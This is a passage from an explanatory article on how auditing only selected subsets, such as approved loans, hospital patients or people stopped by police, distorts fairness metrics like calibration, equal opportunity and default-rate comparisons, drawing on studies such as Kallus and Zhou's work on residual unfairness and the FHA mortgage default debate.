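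If the registry had lost half of the healthy patients in both groups, patients with a score of 0.2 would have a disease rate of 33% in each group. The scores would appear to understate risk equally in both groups, so sufficiency would still hold but calibration would fail. Bareinboim and colleagues note that selection on the outcome does not change odds ratios, which is why case-control studies can work even though researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. Here the odds ratio compares the two groups at the same score, and it stays at 1 because losing half of the healthy patients doubles the odds of disease in both groups.

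### Collider bias

The registry's false gap is an example of collider bias, an association between two things that appears when an analyst looks only at cases that share an effect of both. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* explains it with an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose 10% of people have an ear infection, 10% have a throat infection, neither makes the other more likely, and anyone with either goes to the clinic. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have both infections, 90 have only an ear infection and 90 have only a throat infection. At the clinic, every patient without an ear infection has a throat infection, compared with 10% of those with one. Ear infections seem to protect against throat infections, but only because people with neither infection stayed at home.

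In the registry, having a record is a common effect of group and disease. Group and disease therefore become associated among recorded patients with the same score, even though they are independent among all patients with that score. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) dispute a common assumption in health research that an unrepresentative sample distorts estimates of how common something is but not of associations. Their objection also applies to fairness audits, because a fairness gap is an association between group and error or between group and outcome.

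*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes an auditor who wants to know whether an employer discriminates by political belief but gets most of the data from labour union records. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who got the job. The conservatives in the records are therefore disproportionately people the employer hired, so an employer that treats both groups equally can look biased against liberals.

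Collider bias can also hide discrimination. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts a salary above $50,000 for two of three white employees and one of three black employees, all with the same level of education. Within each suburb, the predictions for white and black employees are identical. The paper treats suburb as a common effect of race and salary, so comparing people within a suburb cancels out a real disparity. Suburb can also be read as a proxy for race, because the model takes it as an input. On either reading, an audit confined to one suburb would miss the disparity.

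Selection can change a metric without depending directly on the outcome. If a loan officer holds one group to a stricter standard on something that predicts repayment but is missing from the file, approved borrowers with the same score will repay at different rates depending on their group.

### Selection on the features

Selection often depends on the information that goes into the score, such as a patient's age or an applicant's credit history. Unlike selection on the score itself, this is harmless for sufficiency only when the score is very good.

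At the second bank, for example, applicants scored 0.5 repay more often if they have long credit histories than if they have short ones. The groups have different mixes of long and short histories, so their repayment rates at that score differ by 12 points, which violates sufficiency. If the bank audited only people with long histories, the difference would disappear. A better score would give the two kinds of applicant different scores. Then everyone in a group with the same score would have the same chance of repaying given their features, and selecting some of them by their features couldn't change the repayment rate.

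Pfohl and colleagues work out the consequences for a score of this kind. Their "subgroup Bayes-optimal" score is the true probability of the outcome given a person's features and group. They suppose that a developer fits such a score to the subset, and they derive which properties it is then certain to have in the full population:

- If selection depends on features, on group or on both, the score is calibrated for every group in the full population and satisfies sufficiency.
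- If selection depends only on the outcome, the score satisfies sufficiency but is no longer calibrated.
- If selection depends on the outcome together with features or group, neither property is certain.

These results hold whatever causal structure links the features, the outcome and the group. They are much weaker for a score that ignores the group. Such a score is certain to satisfy sufficiency only if people with the same features have the same outcome rate in every group and selection depends on features, on group or on the outcome alone.

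Selection on the outcome alone does not change true positive rates, so an audit of the subset would measure the existing gap correctly, as in the registry example. The error-rate results of Pfohl and colleagues are consistent with this. They use a criterion called separation, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group, and which implies equal true positive rates at any common threshold. With a score that is optimal for each group, separation is not guaranteed under any kind of selection, including selection on the outcome alone, because optimal scores generally violate it even in the full population when base rates or features differ between groups.

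Pfohl and colleagues checked part of this in a simulation, training models on 50,000 selected people and evaluating them on 20,000 from the full population. The calibration curves agreed with the theory. When selection depended on outcome and group, it kept 80% of people with Y = 0 in both groups, but 50% of people with Y = 1 in the first group and 25% in the second. A model that fits such data perfectly would, by the odds formula, give people with a true risk of 50% a score of 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. An auditor who tested that model on more data selected the same way would find it calibrated for both groups.

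Whether a real score is close to optimal for every group depends on the task. Using Californian census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity to a model improved its predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly all groups, but made little difference to its predictions of who earned more than $50,000. A model that leaves out race, as many lenders' models do, may therefore fall short of optimal. The theory also describes scores with no error from limited data, but real models do worse for groups with few records.

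Computing a true positive rate requires knowing how common each set of features is in the population, as well as the outcome rate for people with those features. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) examines several ways in which past decisions can leave gaps in training data. In most of them, an analyst can still estimate the outcome rate for people with given features and a given protected attribute, but in none can the analyst recover how common those features are in the population. The first bank's records, for example, contain the correct repayment rate at every score it used to accept, but not the number of applicants it turned away.

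### Prognosis and diagnosis

Doctors see the same difference between metrics when they take a risk model from one clinic to another, since a hospital's patients are a selected subset of the people a general practitioner sees. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) offers an explanation of which metric will change. He defines a shift in case-mix (the mix of patients in a setting) as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

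In prognosis, the features are usually causes of the outcome. For example, age and cholesterol affect whether someone will have a heart attack. A specialist clinic sees more older patients with high cholesterol, but two people with the same risk factors should have the same risk wherever they are seen. A model that is perfectly calibrated in one setting therefore stays calibrated in another, as long as the new setting has no kinds of patient that the old one lacked. But its sensitivity (true positive rate), specificity and AUC can all change.

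In diagnosis, the disease causes the features. A heart attack, for example, produces chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram. A larger share of the hospital's patients have heart attacks, but if each heart attack produces the same signs as elsewhere, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and calibration changes.

In his simulation of a diagnostic test, results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy people and on 1 for people with the disease. The base rate of disease is 20% in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital. A cut-off of 0.5 finds 69% of cases in all three settings, but the chance that someone with a result of exactly 0.5 has the disease equals the setting's base rate. A model calibrated in screening would therefore give people with that result a score of 0.2, although in hospital 50% of them would have the disease.

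In an audit, prognosis resembles selection on the features, and diagnosis resembles selection on the outcome. Predicting repayment is closer to prognosis because income and past debts come before the outcome. When a lender audits a subset, we would therefore expect true positive rates to change more than calibration, as they did at the first bank.

Evidence from real models is limited. Van Amsterdam reused a review of cardiovascular prediction models and compared each model's original AUC with its AUC in later studies. The relative change varied about 8 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 15.1. This fits his prediction, but only 16 of the 1,170 later studies concerned diagnostic models. The review had no figures on calibration, so he could not test the half of the theory that concerns it.

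Older evidence also counts against the diagnostic half. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. One likely reason is that hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Van Amsterdam accepts that sensitivity and specificity vary in this way, and that many diagnostic models include causes such as age alongside symptoms. The spectrum effect matters for fairness if one group reaches hospital later in an illness than another. An audit of hospital patients would then overstate a test's sensitivity among all sick members of that group.

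Van Amsterdam concludes that if a model's calibration and discrimination are both the same in two settings, the settings probably had similar patients, so the comparison provides little evidence of robustness. The evidence is stronger when one metric stays the same and the other changes. An auditor can interpret a comparison between a subset and a later, broader sample the same way.

### Selection types and metrics compared

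In this table, selection depends only on what each row names, and "can change" includes a change of sign.

| Selection depends on | Gap in true positive rate | Sufficiency | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Score, only below the threshold | Can change | Unchanged at the scores that remain | Unchanged |
| Score, including above the threshold | Can change | Unchanged at the scores that remain | Can change |
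| Features, with a score optimal for each group | Can change | Unchanged at the scores that remain | Can change |
| Features, with any other score | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Outcome only | Unchanged | Still holds if it held before, but calibration fails | Size can change, sign cannot |
| Outcome and group | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Outcome and score | Can change | Can change | Can change |

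## Measuring equal opportunity on approved loans only

Repayment is a selective label, because a lender observes it only for the loans it funds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives bail as another example. A court learns whether a defendant commits misconduct before trial only if a judge releases them. If the defendants who stayed in jail would not have committed misconduct, a model that rates them as dangerous will look more accurate than it is.

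The missing outcomes can outnumber the recorded ones. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Nobody knows how the other 5,780 would have turned out. The bank used a scorecard to reject the applicants it thought most likely to default, so the rejected applications are not a random sample.

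Calculating a true positive rate requires counting both the creditworthy people whom the model approves and those it refuses. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that those it refuses are harder to count. A test on past borrowers leaves out creditworthy people whom both the model and the old policy refused, and one group may have many more of them than the other.

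### A 20-point gap that looks like a 5-point lead

Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy applicants (people who would repay). A new model approves 60 of them in the advantaged group and 40 in the disadvantaged group, so the gap in true positive rates is 20 points. The old policy funded all of these approved applicants. It also funded 20 of the 40 creditworthy applicants the new model rejects in the advantaged group, but only 10 of the 60 it rejects in the disadvantaged group.

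| Creditworthy applicants | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy funded, new model approves | 60 | 40 | |
| Old policy funded, new model refuses | 20 | 10 | |
| Both refuse | 20 | 50 | |
| True positive rate, all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +20 points |
| True positive rate, funded borrowers | 60 of 80 (75%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | −5 points |

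Among funded borrowers, the model seems to favour the disadvantaged group by 5 points. As in the hospital example, leaving out missed cases raises both groups' rates. The disadvantaged group's rate rises more because the old policy screened that group more harshly and left out 50 of its missed cases, compared with 20 of the advantaged group's.

The old policy's true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants it funded, here 80% for the advantaged group and 50% for the disadvantaged group. The audit measures the share of those funded, creditworthy borrowers whom the new model would also approve. If the new model approves nobody whom the old policy refused, this share equals the new model's true positive rate divided by the old policy's. The measured gap is therefore negative whenever the ratio of the advantaged group's true positive rate to the disadvantaged group's is higher under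 the old policy than under the new model, as it is here (1.6 against 1.5). A lender that makes its approvals slightly more equal can look as if it has started to favour the disadvantaged group.

The next table varies only how many of the disadvantaged group's other 60 creditworthy applicants the old policy funded. The new model and the advantaged group's records stay the same, and the true gap is 20 points in every row.

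| Others funded in the disadvantaged group | Its rate among funded borrowers | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 of 40 (100%) | −25 points |
| 10 | 40 of 50 (80%) | −5 points |
| 20 | 40 of 60 (67%) | +8 points |
| 40 | 40 of 80 (50%) | +25 points |
| 60 | 40 of 100 (40%) | +35 points |

With 40 others funded, the old policy funded 80 creditworthy applicants in each group, so it treated the groups equally. The measured gap is still too large, because dividing both rates by 0.8 increases the difference between them from 20 points to 25.

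An audit of funded loans can also find a gap where none exists, if the new model approves people whom the old policy turned away. Suppose the new model approves 60 creditworthy applicants in each group, but the old policy had refused 30 of the disadvantaged group's 60. As before, the old policy funded 80 creditworthy people in the advantaged group and 50 in the disadvantaged group. The new model approves 60 of those 80 (75%) and 30 of those 50 (60%), an apparent gap of 15 points. The audit leaves out the 30 creditworthy people whom the old policy wrongly refused and the new model approves, because they never had a loan and so have no repayment record.

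### Equalising the wrong rates

A lender that tried to remove the disadvantaged group's apparent 5-point lead in the first example would widen the real gap. It could lower the advantaged group's threshold until the model approved 64 of that group's 80 creditworthy borrowers, bringing both measured rates to 80%. Among all creditworthy applicants, the model would then approve at least 64% of the advantaged group and still 40% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of at least 24 points.

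*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gave the first general treatment of this problem. Kallus and Zhou consider a lender that uses the method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate threshold for each group to make the true positive rates equal. The lender can equalise the rates only in the data it has. "Residual unfairness" is their term for the gap that remains when the lender applies those thresholds to everyone.

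Their definition of the gap names the population explicitly. The inequity of opportunity between groups a and b, relative to an event E, is

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, E) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b, E)

This is the gap in true positive rates among people for whom E holds, such as funded borrowers or all applicants.

Their Proposition 1 connects the two. Let Δ_a(θ) be group a's true positive rate among all applicants minus its rate among funded borrowers, when the threshold is θ. If the thresholds θ_a and θ_b make the rates among funded borrowers equal, the gap among all applicants is

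Δ_a(θ_a) − Δ_b(θ_b)

To prove this, we subtract one group's rate among all applicants from the other's. Each of these rates is the group's rate among funded borrowers plus Δ, so the rates among funded borrowers cancel when they are equal. When they aren't equal, their difference remains. In the first example, the gap among funded borrowers is −5 points, and Δ is −15 points for the advantaged group and −40 for the disadvantaged group, so the true gap is −5 − 15 + 40 = 20 points.

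### When equalising leaves the disadvantaged group worse off

Kallus and Zhou then ask when this remaining gap will harm the group that the old policy screened more harshly. They use first-order stochastic dominance, which describes one set of scores being higher overall than another. One set dominates another if, at every threshold, its share of scores above the threshold is at least as large as the other's.

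Kallus and Zhou's strong condition concerns the scores of creditworthy people. In the advantaged group, the scores of all applicants must dominate those of funded borrowers, which means the old policy lent to people with relatively low scores. In the disadvantaged group, the scores of funded borrowers must dominate those of all applicants. Δ is then never negative for the advantaged group and never positive for the disadvantaged group. If the score distributions of funded borrowers and applicants differ in at least one group, no equalising thresholds leave the disadvantaged group better off than the advantaged group, and at least one choice of them leaves it worse off. If the distributions differ at every threshold between 0 and 1, every choice leaves it worse off except approving everyone or no one. Kallus and Zhou describe the old policy as having given the advantaged group more "benefit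 of the doubt".

According to the paper, this condition is probably too strong for lending. A lender that wants its money back will choose people with higher scores in both groups, which makes Δ negative for both. The paper's weak condition allows Δ to be negative and requires only that, over some range of thresholds, Δ is always higher for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged group, even when the two groups have different thresholds. Any pair of equalising thresholds in that range then harms the disadvantaged group. If the advantaged group's creditworthy borrowers also have higher scores overall, equalising will always give that group the higher threshold, so the condition needs to hold only for such pairs.

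The same results apply to people who would default. A lender that equalises true and false positive rates among its borrowers can therefore still have a gap in either rate among its applicants.

To illustrate the weak condition, Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half from each group, described by their numbers of bank accounts and missed payments. The disadvantaged group had fewer accounts and more missed payments on average. The old policy funded each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying. Under the paper's formulas, about two-thirds of the advantaged group and one-third of the disadvantaged group would repay, and the old policy would fund about 76% of the advantaged repayers and 54% of the disadvantaged ones. These funding rates are close to the 80% and 50% in the worked example, even though the old policy treated the disadvantaged group no more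 harshly than its actual risk justified.

Any model that equalised true positive rates among funded borrowers at a level between 58% and 95% gave the disadvantaged group a lower true positive rate among all applicants. For every threshold the lender could choose for the advantaged group, equalising the rates on funded data meant setting a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than equalising them on the full data. Kallus and Zhou used the same scores in both populations, so the difference came from who was in the data.

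The simulation assumes that the old policy used only recorded features. Kallus and Zhou note that this assumption may not hold for real loans. For example, some applicants take a better offer elsewhere, and they may be more or less likely to repay than others with the same recorded features.

### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou's main study with real data is about New York's stop, question and frisk programme, which let police stop people in public on reasonable suspicion, question them and sometimes search them. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. The police have records only of the people they stopped, so a model trained on these records has the same problem as one trained on funded loans.

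The model predicted whether searching someone suspected of carrying an illegal weapon would find nothing. Y = 1 means the person is innocent, and a positive decision means the police leave them alone. Kallus and Zhou set thresholds so that, among people the police had stopped, the model targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. To estimate what would happen if the police used the model to choose whom to stop across the city, they weighted the records to match the city's population by race and precinct. They also tried a model that equalised the rates of both kinds of error across groups.

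| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity: stopped people | Equal opportunity: whole city (estimate) | Both errors equalised: stopped people | Both errors equalised: whole city (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

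Under the equal opportunity model, the gap between white and white Hispanic people grows from zero to 9 points. Equalising both errors reduces the gap to 7 points. Among people who were stopped, this second model misses 20% of those with weapons in every group. Across the city, it misses an estimated 22% of white people with weapons and 12% of white Hispanic people with weapons.

The figures for the whole city are much less certain than those for people the police stopped, because nobody searched a sample of New Yorkers the police had not stopped. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within the same race and precinct, people the police did not stop resemble those they did, including on 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. This is hard to believe, since officers stop people for those reasons. The table also has no margins of error. Each rate covers one racial group and the weights depend only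 on race and precinct, so the changes come entirely from the mix of precincts within each group. The study therefore shows that geography alone could make gaps of several points reappear, but it is weak evidence about the error rates New Yorkers would experience.

### Which group the error favours

The harshly screened group fares worse in both of these studies, but Kallus and Zhou use credit card data to show that this is not a general rule. They treat everyone who received a card as the full population, so they know who defaulted, and then hide some of the records. Their two groups are cardholders below and above the median age of about 32.

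When the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes was hidden, equalising true positive rates on the rest disadvantaged younger people over a range of thresholds. When the tenth with the lowest income per dependent was hidden instead, equalising the rates disadvantaged older people. Younger cardholders had lower incomes (a correlation of −0.32 between income and being young) but smaller households, so income per dependent was almost unrelated to age (0.03). An auditor who knows only that a lender screened people by income can't tell which group the measured gap will make look better treated than it is.

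There is also some evidence from fraud detection. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) used more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large European bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A bank that blocks an application as suspicious never finds out whether the applicant was honest, and may later record them as a fraudster. Pombal and colleagues imitated this by assigning applicants to two artificial groups and changing some of the labels in the training data.

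In one test the groups had equal fraud rates, but false labels made the first group look twice as fraudulent as the second. The trained models then wrongly flagged more honest people in the first group. In another test the first group had twice the second group's fraud rate, and false labels hid the difference. The models then tended to have similar error rates in both groups, so the false labels helped the group with more fraud. This supports the idea that selective labels can harm or help a group. But the experiment used wrong labels instead of missing ones and tested their effect on training, so it does not show how far an audit limited to approved applicants would misstate a gap.

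### The Commonwealth Bank study

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) is the closest study of real loan applications. It uses 7,414 personal loan applications that new customers made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of them, meaning it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. Within five months, 2.0% of the funded loans, or roughly 67, had defaulted.

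The study compares applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions with all other applicants. A region counts as disadvantaged if it is in the worst quarter on an official Australian index. These regions accounted for 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans, so about 41% of their applications were funded, compared with about 46% of the rest. The difference in funding rates is much smaller than in the worked example.

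Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues simulated the outcomes. They used a fifth of the applicants to fit one model of who gets funding and another of who defaults, then drew synthetic funding decisions and default outcomes from these models. They trained several kinds of scoring model as if they knew the outcomes only for applicants with synthetic funding. Finally, they evaluated each scoring model on all the applicants in a test set and again on the funded ones alone.

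Evaluating only on funded applicants understated the disparity between regions for every method. It also overstated the AUC of models trained only on funded applicants, including models trained with those applicants reweighted to resemble all applicants. The training method mattered too, but no method made funded applicants a reliable sample for measuring the disparity.

The plotted disparity is the difference in average predicted risk of default between the two kinds of region, not a gap in true positive rates. Average predicted risk covers everyone in a group, whether or not they would repay, and does not involve a threshold. The difference shrinks among approved borrowers because the lender refuses many of the riskiest people, who are more common in one group, and the people left are more alike. A gap in true positive rates need not shrink at the same time.

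The first bank's applicants, from the invented example with 1,000 people in each group, show the difference. Their average scores are 0.50 and 0.20, a gap of 30 points. Among past borrowers, who all scored 0.3 or more, the averages are 0.66 and 0.49, and the gap is about 16 points. What happens to the gap in true positive rates depends on the new threshold:

| Measure | All applicants | Past borrowers |
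|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score | 30 points | 16 points |
| Gap in true positive rate, threshold 0.5 | 15 points | 0.1 points |
| Gap in true positive rate, threshold 0.9 | 49.5 points | 50.7 points |

At a threshold of 0.9, restricting the data to funded applicants slightly increases the gap in true positive rates, even though it nearly halves the gap in average scores. So the Commonwealth Bank result is good evidence that measuring only funded applicants can make two groups look more alike than they are, but it doesn't show whether the bank would have understated or overstated a gap in equal opportunity.

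The result is also limited because the synthetic decisions and outcomes depend only on information in the application, while a real loan officer may fund a loan because of something that isn't in the file. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) examined this possibility in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, using data from a large Australian financial institution. Changing their assumptions about such hidden factors meaningfully changed how the credit scores performed across groups.

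A lender can calculate average predicted risk for every applicant because the calculation doesn't need repayment records. The same is true of many tests that lenders already use. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in American fair lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Those who described tests for disparate impact mentioned adverse impact ratios, which compare approval rates, and standardised mean differences, which compare average scores. Interviewees said that regulators had not prescribed an exact test. One institution compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates, which are known only for people who received loans.

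Tests that don't use outcomes can't replace equal opportunity, because they don't separate applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't. But they allow firmer conclusions when outcomes are missing. Liu and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes replace an existing yes-or-no rule with one that is more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes were, and doesn't widen the difference in approval rates. This result requires no assumptions about how selection worked, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference in true positive rates won't widen.

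### When a lender audits its own approvals

So far the lender has tested a new model on people funded under an older policy. If it instead tests its current policy on the people that policy approved, every creditworthy person in the data has an approval, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the measured gap in equal opportunity is then always zero, whatever the true gap.

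An obvious remedy is to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid and include these predictions in the calculation. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in the predictions affect the result. If μ is a group's true positive rate, the observed rate after filling in the missing outcomes is μ × κ, where

κ = 1 − r × ε / φ

Here r is the share of the group that the policy refuses, and ε is the average prediction error among those refused (positive if the predictions are too optimistic). The share of the group counted as creditworthy once the predictions are included is φ, and κ is the true number of creditworthy people divided by the number counted. The observed gap is the difference between the two groups' values of μ × κ, so it can be wrong even if the predictions are accurate for one group.

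For example, suppose a policy approves 60 of 100 creditworthy people in the advantaged group and 40 of 100 in the disadvantaged group. The predictions correctly count 40 creditworthy people among the advantaged group's refused applicants, but count only 20 among the disadvantaged group's, where there are really 60. The observed approval rates are then 60 of 100 (60%) and 40 of 60 (67%), so the disadvantaged group appears to be 7 points ahead when it is really 20 points behind. If the predictions had counted 85 instead of 20, its observed rate would be 40 of 125 (32%), and it would appear to be 28 points behind. The lender looks fairer to a group when the predictions undercount the creditworthy people among its refused applicants, and less fair when they overcount them.

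To be sure the true gap is no more than 5 points, a lender would therefore need a stricter limit on the observed gap. Valdrighi and colleagues' guarantee requires an observed gap of at most 2.5 points, and less if the predictions are too optimistic. It also limits how much the prediction errors may differ between the groups. Both limits depend on errors among people whose outcomes nobody has seen, so a lender has to estimate those errors from past approvals.

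They also tested what happens when a lender tries to keep the gap among its own approvals small. In their simulated loan market, each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10, which rises by one if they repay a loan and falls by one if they default. Several algorithms learned by trial and error whom to approve. All but one also tried to keep the gap in true positive rates small, but they used different information to measure it.

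| Algorithm | Outcomes used to measure the gap | True gap, whichever group it favours | Lender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None, as it only maximises reward | 38 points | 1,625 |
| POCAR | Accepted applicants | 37 points | 1,627 |
| FOCOPS | Accepted applicants | 41 points | 1,627 |
| ELBERT | Accepted applicants | 30 points | 1,630 |
| POCAR with full information | All applicants | 5 points | 1,157 |
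| SELLF, the paper's own method | Accepted applicants, plus predictions for the rest | 3 points | 1,246 |

The clearest comparison is between two versions of POCAR, one given only accepted applicants' outcomes and the other given everyone's. The first always measured a gap of zero, so it made no correction and left almost the same true gap as the algorithm that ignored fairness. The second reduced the true gap to 5 points, but its reward fell by 29%. Without refused applicants' outcomes, Valdrighi and colleagues' own method did about as well as the second version, partly because it approved more applicants whose repayment was uncertain and so learned more about the kinds of people it would otherwise have refused.

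## Comparing default rates among approved borrowers

A lender that audits its current policy on its own approvals can't measure equal opportunity, but it can compare how often each group's approved borrowers repay. This rate is the positive predictive value, and selective labels don't affect it because the lender records repayment for the borrowers it approves. Economists have long used this comparison to test for discrimination. Its weakness is that it averages over all approved borrowers, while a stricter standard for one group changes the decision only for applicants near the cut-off.

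### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker, who introduced the test in 1957, reasoned that a lender biased against a group will approve only that group's safest applicants. The group's approved borrowers should then repay more often than other approved borrowers. Yinger (1996), in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, quotes a 1993 magazine column in which Becker argued that if banks discriminate, default rates on the loans they approve for black and Hispanic applicants "should be lower, not higher, than those on mortgage loans to whites".

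Becker's column was part of a dispute over a study by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. After controlling for every credit characteristic that lenders said they considered, the researchers had found that lenders were about 60% more likely to turn down black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Black borrowers defaulted more often on average, and several columnists took this as proof that lenders did not discriminate.

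The outcome test is now one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). Researchers also apply it to police searches by comparing how often officers find something illegal.

### The average borrower and the borrower at the cut-off

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying. It approves applicants from the advantaged group if that probability is at least 0.80, but requires at least 0.85 from the disadvantaged group.

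| Approved borrowers | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.80 | 0.85 | |
| Near the cut-off | 20%, who repay at 0.82 | 80%, who repay at 0.86 | −4 points |
| Far above it | 80%, who repay at 0.98 | 20%, who repay at 0.98 | 0 points |
| Repayment rate, all approved | 94.8% | 88.4% | +6.4 points |

The disadvantaged group faces the stricter rule, yet its borrowers default more than twice as often (11.6% against 5.2%). An auditor using Becker's test would conclude that the lender favours that group. As at the first bank, the default rate is higher because the groups have different mixes of safe and borderline borrowers. Using the disadvantaged group's weights, the 6.4-point gap splits into −3.2 points from differences within subsets and +9.6 points from composition.

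Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes many borrowers who are far from the margin. It can even make a lender look less fair for treating people equally. Suppose the lender lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 0.80 and, for every 100 existing borrowers in that group, gains 25 who repay at a rate of 82%. The group's repayment rate falls to 87.1%, and the gap grows from 6.4 points to 7.7.

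Sufficiency doesn't expose the double standard either, because the lender's probabilities are accurate for both groups.

If we compare only borrowers near the cut-off, the disadvantaged group does repay more often, by 4 points, as Becker's reasoning predicts for a group held to a higher standard. Leaving out the safest borrowers helps because they would get a loan under either cut-off, so their repayment is no evidence of which one the lender used. But the subset has to be narrower still to show the full 5-point difference between the cut-offs.

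### The mortgage default studies

Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) made the best-known attempt to apply Becker's idea to mortgages in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*. They warned that comparing average default rates can mislead when one group has more highly qualified borrowers (the problem of infra-marginality), so they compared borrowers with similar records.

Their data covered nearly 220,000 mortgages from 1987 to 1989, all insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, and mostly taken out by people with small deposits. In their model, lenders give conventional loans to the safest applicants, FHA loans to the middle band, and nothing to the rest. If lenders demand more of black applicants at both boundaries, some who narrowly miss a conventional loan become some of the safest FHA borrowers. Lenders also refuse FHA loans to black applicants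 at the risky end of the middle band. Both effects should make black FHA borrowers default less often than white FHA borrowers with the same recorded characteristics.

Berkovec and colleagues found that, among loans made in 1987, 9.0% of black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers had defaulted by early 1993. After they controlled for about 100 characteristics of the loan, borrower and neighbourhood, black borrowers' default rate was still about 2 percentage points higher. The adjusted odds of default were about 1.4 times as high for black borrowers as for white borrowers in the 1987 and 1988 loans, and 1.9 times as high in the 1989 loans. No other racial or ethnic group differed consistently from white borrowers.

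The data didn't include credit history. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this omission could inflate the coefficient for black borrowers by as much as 40%, which was not enough to change its sign. They concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread racial bias, but listed several caveats.

Controlling for recorded characteristics only partly solves the problem. If the records captured everything the lender knew, people with identical records would have identical risk, and a stricter standard would change how many of them got loans without changing how often they defaulted. The test therefore works only if lenders know something that researchers don't. It also requires this hidden information to have the same distribution in both groups. Otherwise, the infra-marginality problem remains even among borrowers with identical records.

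Yinger's main objection concerns information that even the lender lacks, such as whether a borrower has relatives who would help with missed payments. If minority borrowers have less of this kind of support, they can default more often even though lenders hold them to a higher standard. Lenders may also notice the pattern and mark down every minority applicant because of the group's average. This practice, called statistical discrimination, is illegal, and Berkovec and colleagues accepted that their results were compatible with it.

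Yinger also pointed out that the recorded defaults were mostly foreclosures, which depend on a decision by the lender. A lender that negotiates with white borrowers in arrears but forecloses on black borrowers creates a gap in recorded defaults. Finally, lenders care about returns, and some defaults cost them much more than others. Berkovec and colleagues had some evidence that losses after default also tended to be higher for black borrowers.

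Other critics went further. Ross (1996) argued in *Flaws in the Use of Loan Defaults To Test for Mortgage Lending Discrimination* that the default test is biased against finding discrimination, and that some of the biases don't affect studies of loan approvals. Galster (1996) argued in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination* that loan performance can't clearly indicate discrimination, whether lenders act from prejudice or for profit. Bradford and Shlay complained that neither side based its assumptions on how FHA lending works in practice.

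Berkovec and colleagues maintained in *Response to Critiques of "Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance"* (1996) that the objections did not invalidate the use of loan performance data. Their critics Ross, Galster and Yinger again denied that the default approach was a viable test in *Rejoinder to Berkovec, Canner, Gabriel, and Hannan* (1996).

Berkovec and colleagues themselves noted that missing variables probably bias default studies and approval studies in opposite directions. If minority applicants are riskier in ways the data don't show, a default study will tend to miss discrimination and an approval study will tend to find too much of it. The higher default rate among black borrowers is therefore weak evidence that lenders treated black applicants fairly. Some advocates still rely on this kind of evidence. R Street's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate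 impact* holds that a group with higher default rates, after adjustment for risk, has no disparate-impact problem.

### Inferring the cut-off

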